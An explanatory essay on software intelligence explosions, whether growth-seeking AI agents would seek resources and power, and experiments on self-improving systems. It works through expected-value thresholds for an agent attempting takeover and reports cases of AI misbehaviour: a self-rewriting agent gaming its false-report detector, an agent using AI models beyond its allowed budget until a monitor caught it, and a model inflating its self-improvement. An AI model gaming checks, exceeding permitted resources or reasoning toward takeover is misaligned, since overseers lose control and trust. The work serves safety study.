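Suppose the stock of chips stopped growing just as AIs became able to do all AI research. Each better method would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find more methods. If this loop is strong enough, progress speeds up without new hardware, an outcome called a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025) think this is plausible in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, but they examine two obstacles. Fixed compute limits how many experiments the AI researchers can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months.

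The dispute is mostly about whether research needs many large experiments. A lab with a million AI researchers and no new chips will make rapid progress if clever researchers can learn as much from a few small experiments. But if every idea needs a large test, most of those researchers will be waiting for compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this into a formula that economists often use for two inputs:

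F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the effective research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights and fixed compute, more labour multiplies research effort as follows:

| Labour | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
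|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 1,000 times as much | 330 | 32 | 2.0 | 1 |

When σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort. An explosion would then require each advance to make the next so much easier to find that progress would run away even with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible. When σ is above 1, an explosion is possible even if ideas get somewhat harder to find. A lab at the ceiling would still improve. If its methods got better by the same amount each year, it would keep gaining indefinitely, but by a smaller percentage each time.

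Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the amount of compute per employee rose even faster than the relative price of compute fell. This gives σ = 2.58, which means that labour and compute can easily replace each other.

A second version defines the size of an experiment as a fraction of the size of the lab's training runs for its main models. Those runs kept growing, so the cost of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the labs didn't shift their spending towards people. This version gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

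So the answer depends on whether a small experiment stays informative as the best models grow. The data can't settle this. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most labs' research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The second version therefore assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, even though that number is one of the two inputs being studied. The first version's estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold that separates an easy substitute from a bottleneck.

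Evidence from other parts of the economy is also indirect. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's case for a bottleneck, which relies on evidence that labour and equipment often can't easily replace each other in other industries. Epoch AI conceded that it knew of no good estimate of how easily they can do so in AI research.

Critics of the bottleneck argument say that the formula gives absurd results over large changes. If a lab had today's staff but only an abacus for a computer, then with σ = 0.5 and equal weights at that starting point, the formula implies that a building full of modern chips could at most double the lab's research effort. In a reply to critics, Whitfill accepts that σ may not stay constant. If it starts above 1 and falls below 1 as AI labour multiplies, progress could accelerate for a while and then slow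 down.

The history of better methods gives some support to the bottleneck side. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes account for 88% of the gains in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. They are the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Chinchilla's new balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both help more when a lab uses more compute. If compute had not grown, the same discoveries would have improved efficiency much less, so some of the apparent progress in methods came from growth in hardware.

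Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They expect this acceleration to end eventually, as software approaches the best that the hardware can run, after which further capability would again need more compute.

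## Would an agent that values growth seek resources and power?

Once an agent has used up the improvements available in its methods, it can grow only by getting more compute. A growth goal might therefore turn out to be a goal of gathering resources under another name. We can call the case for this the collapse argument. It has five premises:

1. The agent becomes more capable when it has more resources.
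2. Its goal has no upper limit, so further growth always counts as better.
3. It values nothing else that would compete for the resources or rule out taking them.
4. It plans far enough ahead to benefit from resources that take time to gather.
5. It can take the resources, and the effort and risk don't outweigh the growth they bring.

If all five conditions hold, the agent keeps gathering compute, energy and money for as long as it can, and tries to gain control over anyone who might take them away. An observer could hardly tell it apart from an agent whose final goal was resources.

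*Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a strong version of this argument for superintelligent AI with almost any mixture of goals. Such an AI has a use for every star it can reach if even one of its preferences is open-ended. It would also want to stop humans from building rivals, because it would rather not share those resources. The page adds that an AI resembling today's language models might want to get larger or smarter for its own sake, because many of its preferences could be about what happens inside it, and satisfying those as fully as possible would take bigger computers.

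### Testing the premises

Capability rises with resources, but if methods stay the same, each equal gain in capability requires multiplying compute by the same factor. An agent that values only growth would still seek resources despite these diminishing returns, and it would need more of them for each further gain.

Many measures of growth have an upper limit. Nobody can score more than 100% on an exam, and an agent's empowerment can't exceed the number of bits its sensors can register. Cohen and colleagues note that agents with only a finite amount of information to gain explore for it less and less often. But a limit does little to restrain an agent that is still far below it. The last gains before the limit may also take the most resources, much as early discoveries in physics took prisms and pendulums and later ones took particle accelerators. And an agent that can add sensors to itself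 can raise its limit on empowerment.

Whether an agent has values that compete with growth depends on what else its designers put into its goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of robbing a bank. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent with growth as its only final goal has no such values, and adding a second goal doesn't necessarily supply them. For example, an AI translator that values only growth and translated pages could use a stolen data centre to pursue both, and would have no objection to stealing it.

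Whether the agent gathers resources can depend on how far ahead it plans. Suppose building a data centre sets an agent back by one unit of growth now and brings five units ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, those five units are worth about 1.7 today, so the agent builds. With a factor of 0.8, they are worth about 0.5, so it doesn't. An agent that doesn't discount cares only about its final level of capability, because its total growth is that level minus its starting level. It could spend nearly its whole life gathering resources and turn them into skill at the end.

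Empowerment has its own horizon, the number of steps over which the agent measures its influence. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) notes that the choice of horizon significantly affects behaviour. For example, a factory that takes a hundred steps to start up adds nothing to an agent's current empowerment if the horizon is five steps.

### When would taking everything pay?

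An agent can often get resources by earning money and renting computers. It is harder to say when it would try to seize them. Suppose an agent has 1% of the world's compute, and every tenfold increase in compute adds one unit of capability. Taking the other 99% would add two units. If its methods improve threefold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimated, research on its own machines adds about half a unit a year. Taking over every computer in the world would then add as much capability as about four years of research.

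Suppose also that the agent doesn't discount, expects 20 more years of such research, and would be switched off for good if a takeover attempt failed. Continuing the research is worth 10 units to it, and a successful takeover is worth 12. An attempt with a chance q of success is worth 12q on average, which is more than 10 only if q is above 83%. This threshold changes if better methods have run out, or if the goal also counts being switched off as a loss of the agent's existing capability, here another 10 units.

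| Growth still to come from better methods | Does losing existing capability count? | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | No | 83% |
| 10 units | Yes | 91% |
| None | No | Any chance at all |
| None | Yes | 83% |

An agent that has run out of better ways to grow and is rewarded only for gains would gamble on any chance of success, because it has nothing to lose. Designers who leave losses out of the reward to encourage experiment also remove a reason for caution. The high thresholds in the other rows depend on capability rising with the logarithm of compute. If capability rose in proportion to compute, a takeover would make the agent's final capability a hundred times greater, and a chance of success just over 1% would be enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

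In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney defines an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position allows everything that another does and more, a rational agent never does worse by choosing it. If the extra options improve the agent's prospects whatever its goals, it will also accept at least a small risk to get them. Most real choices, however, open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that a ranking by power can still predict some of these choices better than chance when the agent's goals are unknown, but that no such ranking can cover every choice.

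His proof compares the power to rule out one outcome, leaving the rest equally likely, with the power to make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With three outcomes, the second kind of power gives the chosen outcome a probability of 3/5 and the other two 1/5 each. The table applies this comparison to a growth agent that might be shut down, carry on, or take over.

| How capability rises with compute | Value of shutdown, carrying on, takeover | Average value if it can rule one out | Average value if it can make one likelier |
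|---|---|---|---|
| With the logarithm | 0, 10, 12 | 11 | 9.2 |
| In proportion | 0, 1, 100 | 50.5 | 60.2 |

If returns are logarithmic, the agent resembles those Tarsney calls easy to please, which find most outcomes nearly as good as the best. It mainly wants the power to prevent shutdown. An agent with proportional returns is hard to please, and mainly wants the power to make a takeover more likely. The easy-to-please agent isn't necessarily safe, since preventing shutdown may mean controlling the people who could shut it down.

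Tarsney expects almost any agent to find near-absolute power tempting, unless its prospects are already very good or seeking that power would require it to give up a great deal. He thinks the argument is much less predictive in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power and pursuing it is very risky.

An agent can also sometimes gain power without taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering pizza and each would accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly a contest when parties want different things and won't give way, as would probably happen between an agent that wanted all the electricity for computing and people who wanted to heat their homes.

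### Empowerment

An agent that maximises empowerment would seek power even if the collapse argument were wrong, because its goal is to increase its control. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) cites earlier work predicting that such agents will modify their environments, gather resources and try to survive.

Other people can lower this agent's empowerment just by being unpredictable, so it has a reason to make them predictable. A reliable lamp switch gives the robot 1 bit of empowerment. If a housemate comes in afterwards and flips the lamp half the time at random, the robot's choice no longer affects what it will see, and the switch gives it no empowerment. If the housemate never touches the lamp, or flips it every time, the robot keeps the full bit. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that an agent's empowerment can stay high around others if they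 behave in regular or submissive ways, and that when agents compete for resources, each has to keep finding new places with high control or defend its old one.

The agent might also be satisfied with few resources. The same paper warns that it may become obsessed with a switch that has many settings, because such a switch is easy to control. A dial with a million positions and a clear display gives about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000), compared with 5.93 for five steps in an open room. An agent with such a dial might leave the rest of the world alone, except to make sure that nobody took the dial or cut the power.

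Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that this kind of drive can lead to power-seeking even when the power serves no further reward. They imagine an agent choosing between a region where it has many possible actions and one where it has few. If both give the same short-term reward, an agent that cares only about reward might be indifferent, but an empowerment-seeking agent prefers the region where it has more control. The paper is theoretical and has no experiments.

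Hayashi and Takahashi also argue that AIXI, the ideal reward-seeking agent, maximises empowerment even though its goal doesn't mention it. Their derivation uses an estimate of empowerment that a learning agent can work with:

estimated empowerment = true empowerment − gap between the agent's learned policy and the best one

As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero and its estimate rises, but its actual control may not. For example, if the robot is in the corridor, where its true five-step empowerment is 3.46 bits, learning might raise its estimate from 2.46 to 3.46. It now knows what it can do in the corridor, but the equation gives it no reason to leave for the open room. For reward-seeking agents, the conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that getting more reward often requires more control. For an agent whose final goal is empowerment, that claim is true by definition, because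 empowerment is the control it seeks.

### Learning progress

An agent rewarded for learning progress has reason to seek resources only where a shortage limits its learning. If its record contains many patterns it hasn't had time to find, more compute will help. If it has already explained everything it can see, it needs better sensors or somewhere new to look. No amount of compute will make the random lamp predictable. Money is useful in most cases because it can buy whatever is in short supply. Tarsney likewise treats money, energy and compute as all-purpose resources, though he concedes that assuming they help with every possible aim is quite an idealization.

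An agent that cheats would still have reason to seek resources, even though it would learn almost nothing of value. In Yudkowsky's encryption example, the reward depends on the length of the encrypted stream, so an agent with twice the storage can get about twice as much reward from each key and would have a use for all the storage it could get.

An agent rewarded for learning progress gets no reward for controlling people in itself. People are complicated, so the agent has some reason to leave them as they are while it is still learning to predict them. That reason weakens as it learns, but people would still use electricity that the agent could use, and they might still switch it off, which could give it a reason to control them.

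### Information gain

An agent that wants information has to run experiments and survive to see the results. These needs can conflict. Cohen and colleagues proved that if a reward-seeking agent is guaranteed to perform as well as possible in the end, its exploration will eventually destroy or incapacitate it. They describe three such agents, two of which explore by seeking information gain.

Suppose one of these agents keeps finding itself in the same situation, and after trying some action there a number of times, it gives up on that action for good. There is always a possible world that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which one more try would bring the highest reward forever. The agent would do badly in that world, which breaks the guarantee. So it has to keep trying every action. If an action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of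 surviving is 37% after 100 tries and about 0.004% after 1,000.

The proof assumes that there is no way to get nearly the highest reward forever in the real world, since an agent that had found one could stop exploring. The agent escapes destruction only if it eventually runs out of opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an agent that can do much in the real world can usually find a way to destroy itself.

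The theorem applies to any event, including the agent's own destruction. If such an agent keeps having a real chance of wrecking a power station, it will eventually either wreck one or lose the ability to.

A pure information-gain agent doesn't have to meet a guarantee of this kind, so the theorem doesn't show that it will destroy itself. But it can keep experimenting long after a reward-seeking agent would have stopped. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one button always pays half a point, and another might start paying a full point at some unknown step, or never. For AIXI, one early press of the uncertain button raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed press at step 100, the chance that the button will ever pay is only 1 in 103, so AIXI does better to leave it alone. An agent that wants only information doesn't care about losing the half point, so it has no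 reason to stop pressing the button until another action would be more informative.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor it can trust, such as a human pilot if the task is flying. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that it defers less and less.

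### Counting options

Researchers have also tried to show that power is useful for most goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) define power as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals, and count how many goals favour keeping options open.

Suppose an agent can go left and be shut down, or go right and choose between a small laboratory and a large one. It values the best of these three outcomes at 3, the next at 2 and the worst at 1, so there are six possible orderings.

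| Shutdown | Small laboratory | Large laboratory | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Four of the six orderings favour going right, because two of the three outcomes lie that way. If the values are instead random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 1/2 on average, and the better of the two laboratories 2/3. With a thousand outcomes on the right, shutdown would come first in only one of every 1,001 orderings. The proof is that whenever an agent prefers to go left, swapping the values of shutdown and one of the laboratories produces an agent that prefers to go right.

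Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where a player who runs into a ghost is stuck on the final screen. For most possible goals defined over the game's states, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does best to avoid the ghosts, even if its goal has nothing to do with the usual score.

The theorems cover only agents that act optimally in finite environments they can fully observe. They also don't prove that agents gather resources at the expense of others. Turner and colleagues conjecture that this happens when an agent gives the far future almost full weight. Turner has since called the focus on optimal agents misleading for alignment work. He prefers a follow-up he wrote with Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which finds similar tendencies in agents far from optimal, as long as changing their goals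 can redirect their choices.

Counting is unnecessary when an agent's goal is growth. The agent can't grow if it is shut down, and if the large laboratory allows more growth than the small one, the agent has the values in the last row of the table. Turner and colleagues mention a similar case in Atari games, where staying alive helps an agent both satisfy its curiosity and finish the game.

### Which objections still apply to a growth agent?

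Thorstad thinks that writers on AI risk often move too quickly between three claims: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that neither the theorems nor the usual informal arguments establish the last and strongest claim.

Thorstad objects that swapping an agent's values tells us about other agents, not the one we have. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives us a robber, but it doesn't show that Thorstad could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of ways to rank them that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime. This objection is a serious problem for predicting what an AI with unknown goals will do. It matters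 much less for a growth agent, because we already know that its goal favours staying switched on. Tarsney's result that options can't always be ranked by power also matters much less here, because it too concerns agents whose goals we don't know.

Thorstad also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, counting states implies that most agents would choose to go there. So either designers have an easy way to make AI safe, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

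Whether a growth agent would want to go to Dreamland depends on how its designers define growth. An empowerment agent that could perceive each of a million states would have about 20 bits of control there after a single step, and might go willingly. An agent that wants to learn would soon learn all it could from the sheep. A Dreamland full of unsolved mathematics could occupy it for much longer, but it would still want to take a faster computer with it.

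Thorstad's point about the strongest claim holds up better. Avoiding shutdown is far from disempowering humanity, and an agent can seek power in Turner and colleagues' sense in order to save the whales. A growth goal closes part of that gap because it gives the agent a use for very large amounts of resources. But it doesn't settle whether seizing them is worth the risk. In the earlier example, the chance of success the agent needed ranged from almost zero to 91%. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An agent that still had a lot to learn from people would lose something by that.

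The objection from competing values doesn't apply to an agent whose only goal is growth, but developers may find such an agent hard to build. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and explained why that would be wrong. A language model trained to seek growth might similarly keep other values it had learned from human writing. An agent built directly from one of the formulas would have no such values. A model's answer about an imagined situation is also weak evidence of how it would act given a real opportunity.

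### Could training turn power into an end?

The collapse argument is about an agent that accurately pursues the goal its designers wrote down, but training might produce a different kind of agent. In *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* (2024), Alex Turner, the lead researcher on the option-counting theorems, argues that AIs could come to seek power for its own sake. Developers train agents to complete tasks reliably, and many tasks involve gaining some power, such as money or computing time. Training therefore repeatedly rewards power-seeking steps, and may strengthen a general tendency to gain power for the AI itself. On the Alignment Forum, Turner gives this a "decent chance" of happening.

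In a mild case, an AI reserves a little more compute than its experiments need, as a precaution. In a dangerous case, an AI copies itself to another cluster in case something happens to the original, and reasons that this best serves its user. Neither AI needs a long-term plan, and both might otherwise care about people. Turner compares this behavior to flattery in chatbots, which he suspects arose because developers rewarded answers that people approved of.

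The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that this looks the same as seeking power as a means. A capable agent facing many kinds of unexpected problems should keep some savings and spare compute, even if it can't say what they are for, just as people buy insurance. Gwern also doubted that it matters whether some part of the agent "intrinsically" wants power, since muscles contract in response to signals without having any further goal, and the movement still serves a purpose. According to a commenter, Turner answered that he meant the agent as a whole would seek power without any wider plan that called for it.

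An agent that seeks power only as a means to growth would behave differently from one that values power itself when power stops being useful, and a growth goal would make such cases fairly easy to construct. If an agent earns reward for becoming more capable, a large share of its rewards would come shortly after it gained extra compute, so training might teach it to value compute directly. To test this, researchers could give it a task where more compute can't improve its score. It would keep buying compute if it had come to value it directly. An agent that valued only growth would buy no more than a reserve for emergencies, which should shrink if the researchers also removed the risk of running short.

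Preventing this during training is harder, because the wanted and the unwanted motive lead to the same actions on most tasks. Rewarding good results or sensible-looking steps could strengthen either one. Turner suggests basing some of the training signal on the model's internal activity, where the two motives might look different. He reports no experiments, but predicts that agents will be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that in unfamiliar situations they will seek power in ways that don't fit any larger plan. Gwern thinks both predictions have already come true, and would expect the same of any flexible, intelligent agent.

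## What have systems rewarded for improving themselves done so far?

Turner's predictions are about what training does to an agent. Researchers have built many systems whose rewards resemble a growth goal, and most have become better at something. Some have also raised their scores without getting better, and at least one agent told to improve another model used resources outside its budget.

### Curiosity and the noisy TV

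The agents in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) earned reward only for events they failed to predict. They learned to play many Atari games with no reward for points, and one playing Mario got through more than 11 levels. When agents played both sides of Pong, they kept rallies going. Game design explains some of this success, because designers introduce new things in an order that guides players, so an agent looking for novelty tends to progress.

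The researchers then put a TV showing random images into a maze. This trap, known as the noisy TV problem, is the same one that kept the surprise-seeking robot in front of the random lamp. The TV slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually found the maze's reward consistently. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies watching the TV as reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the designers wanted.

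One attempted remedy was to have the agent predict only the features of a scene linked to its own actions. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how this failed once the agent had a remote control, because the noise then depended on its actions.

Schmidhuber's remedy of rewarding improvement in prediction works better. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested both of his early rewards in a grid where half the squares were predictable and half showed random patterns. After 35,000 steps, the agent rewarded for errors had an average error of 7.1 on the predictable squares, about the same as the lowest possible error on pure noise. The agent rewarded for improvement had cut its error to 2.9.

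### Models that set their own exercises

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, applied a similar idea to language models. One model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes small programming puzzles, each consisting of a program, an input and an output. As solver, it has to work out whichever of the three is missing, and Python checks the answer. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

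proposer's reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

If the solver succeeds in four of eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.5. If it succeeds in only one, the proposer earns 0.875. If it always succeeds or always fails, the proposer earns nothing. Badly formatted answers also incur penalties.

Zhao and colleagues call this a learnability reward and intend it to measure how much the model would improve by practising the task, but the rule measures only difficulty. Suppose a puzzle asks for the last digit of a calculation too long for the solver to carry out. If the solver guesses and is right one time in ten, the proposer earns 0.9 even though the solver learns nothing, just as it would learn nothing from watching a noisy TV.

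The models nevertheless improved on outside tests that were not used in their training. The table gives average scores before and after.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

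The 7-billion-parameter coding model averaged 50.4 across the two subjects. The best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected averaged 48.6.

The growth-like reward explains only a small part of this. Zhao and colleagues also trained a general 7-billion-parameter model with rewards for both proposing and solving puzzles, and its average score rose from 39.8 to 46.8. When they trained only the solver and gave the proposer no reward, the average still reached 45.4. So 5.6 of the 7 points came from practising on self-made puzzles with checked answers, and only 1.4 came from rewarding the model for making the puzzles hard but solvable.

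The Llama model also produced some odd reasoning, writing in one puzzle that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans." Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and recommend further study. One strange sentence is weak evidence that the model had a plan, particularly since it had no way to act on one.

Self-set exercises work less well when the answers can't be checked as strictly as Python can check code. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), a challenger writes prompts, a solver answers them, and another model judges the answers. After 500 rounds, the challenger wrote a prompt about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it wrote one requesting instructions for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank. Some of the self-play degenerated into nonsense. With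 one judge, the solver learned to answer most questions in Python code, even when code didn't help. When the researchers also rewarded the challenger and solver for the quality of the exchange, training could continue more or less indefinitely.

*SWE-growth* (2026) adds a teacher model to self-play on software repairs. Out of 688 tasks, training raised the number the student model solved from 195 to 208, while its teacher solved 192. With a stronger teacher, the trained student solved 20 tasks that neither the teacher nor the untrained student had solved. Some of those could be luck, since a model's answers vary between attempts, but the student clearly did more than copy its teacher.

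A teacher rewarded for its student's improvement can cheat by giving away the answers. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trained tutors of 4 to 27 billion parameters on a student's learning gain, and found that this reward favours teaching over telling only when it measures what the student can do alone, not what the tutor has just told it. With that measure, the largest tutor scored highest for teaching of any tested on a set of mathematics dialogues. The student was another language model with fixed parameters, so we don't know how much a person would have learned.

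### Agents that rewrite their own code

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tests each change to its code, rather than requiring a proof as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. It starts with one coding agent, made of a language model and the program that runs it, and changes only the program.

Each round begins by choosing an agent from an archive of earlier versions. Agents with high scores and few descendants are the most likely to be chosen. A separate model reads the records of the agent's failures and suggests one improvement, and the agent edits its own code to make it. The new version then takes a coding test. It joins the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one later.

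After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered.

| Procedure | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full procedure | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always build on the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
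| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always build on the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The best agent scored 30.7% on all the tasks in Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, down from 38% on a smaller set of them. A drop like this is normal when researchers pick the top scorer on a small test, for the reasons Mittal and Gupta describe. The score was still more than twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The improvements also carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older Claude model that the agents had used, the starting agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%.

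Most of the changes were sensible engineering, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or trying several solutions and choosing the best. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The versions with the original editor or without an archive cost about $10,000 each, so the budgets weren't equal.

The gaming came in a side experiment, where Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from reporting that they had used a tool when they hadn't. They scored each new version on how well it avoided these false reports. One version got a perfect score by interfering with how the researchers detected false reports, without fixing the problem. Another made real progress and came second. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that such gaming was more common when the agents could see the code.

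*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants, which is close to Dewey's idea that growth should lead to further growth. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task.

The newest experiments also let agents retrain models. In *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), six AI agents tried to improve a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each agent had $500 for each of five tests, and could change the model's training data, training settings and the program around it. Scores rose in 29 of 30 cases. Claude Opus 5 did best overall, raising the model's score on competition mathematics from 32% to 98% and on SWE-bench from 18% to 50%. Agents could practise on the same tasks used for the final scores, so some of the gain may not carry over to new tasks.

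In these runs, one AI was improving another. When Meng and colleagues had a smaller Qwen model improve itself, the model raised its score on six practice tasks from 0.58 to 0.75 and submitted that version. Its score on the full set of 37 tasks fell slightly, from 0.567 to 0.563.

### Agents told simply to improve

*RSI-Env* by Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) uses a goal closer to pure growth. The agent's instructions are to improve a system's capabilities, choose the direction itself and avoid making existing abilities worse. The prompt doesn't include a named test or any scores. The agent has ten rounds of up to three hours, and may stop once it can't find another justified improvement.

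The system was Qwen3.8-27B with a very simple program around it. In one run it worked on itself, and in two others a stronger OpenAI model worked on it.

| Who made the changes | Hours used, of 30 | Science questions | Competition mathematics | Command-line tasks | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting system) | | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| Qwen itself | 29.0 | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
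| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.3 | 60.6% | 36.7% | 9.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.0 | 70.7% | 60.0% | 11.2% | 79.8% |

Every run scored lower on command-line tasks and factual questions, despite the instruction to avoid losses. The agents could easily have missed this because they had no scores to look at. Qwen's eight-point gain in science looks substantial, but its gain in mathematics was just three more correct answers in 90 attempts.

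The trade-off was larger when Qu and colleagues gave Qwen a narrower instruction, to improve its use of knowledge. Its factual score rose from 82% to 85%, and the updated system then raised it to 88%. Over the same run, its science score fell from 65.2% to 53.0%. Whether the system became more capable overall depends on how much weight each skill gets.

An agent that judges its own progress can also keep "improving" without changing much. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. In one condition, the prompt read "Your task is to create a better version of yourself" and left the meaning of "better" to the model. In another, it set no goal. The models could test each draft in conversation and declare themselves finished at any time.

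Six models declared themselves finished in 15 of 18 runs when given no goal, but in only seven of 18 when told to improve. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped in all six of their improvement runs, usually after one or two versions, and GPT-5.1 stopped in one of three. GPT-4o, Grok-4 and Gemini-3 Pro never stopped by choice in their nine runs.

Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 versions. The prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words, but the model kept replacing words with grander ones, such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded", and called one such edit a "remarkable evolution". Claude Opus 4.5 discarded 72% of its drafts, while GPT-4o discarded fewer than 4% across all its runs, so it could keep reporting growth indefinitely.

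### Have any of them sought more resources?

None of the reported runs in *RSIGym* spent its whole budget, though the agents could check at any time how much money they had left. Over five tests, GPT-6 Sol spent 6.5% of its budget and Claude Opus 5.5 spent 83%. Doubling the budget in four cases raised the score in three, but two of those gains were very small.

But Meng and colleagues had to stop one run and left it out of their results. Shortly after the run began, Claude Opus 5 found a way to use other AI models without paying from its budget. It checked that its balance wasn't falling and tried about 14 models, although the rules allowed it only one. A monitoring system alerted the researchers after 15 successful requests, worth about six cents. Claude was working on an ordinary improvement task and was probably not short of money so early in the run.

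Models seem to rarely seek more capabilities or power unless someone asks them to. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) ran agents 18 times with no task, and none of them asked for more capabilities. *SysAdmin* (2026) gave seven leading models system administration work that offered chances to gain power. An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 1.82% of cases, and 40 cases remained after correction for the judge's mistakes. In another 40 runs, the researchers told the models to "acquire additional system privileges" and "persist despite termination signals". The judge flagged every one of these runs, so the models were evidently able to seek power in these settings, though they usually didn't without such instructions.

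These experiments don't show what a growth agent would do with a real opportunity to grow. Absolute Zero's proposer could write puzzles but had no way to rent a computer. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran in isolation with strict time limits, and Stroganov's models could change only a page of text. Researchers fixed the compute in advance in nearly all these experiments, so the agent usually had no way to get more. *SysAdmin* offered opportunities but gave the models ordinary work, while *RSI-Env* gave them an open-ended growth goal but only a fixed set of machines.

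### The gap between reward and goal

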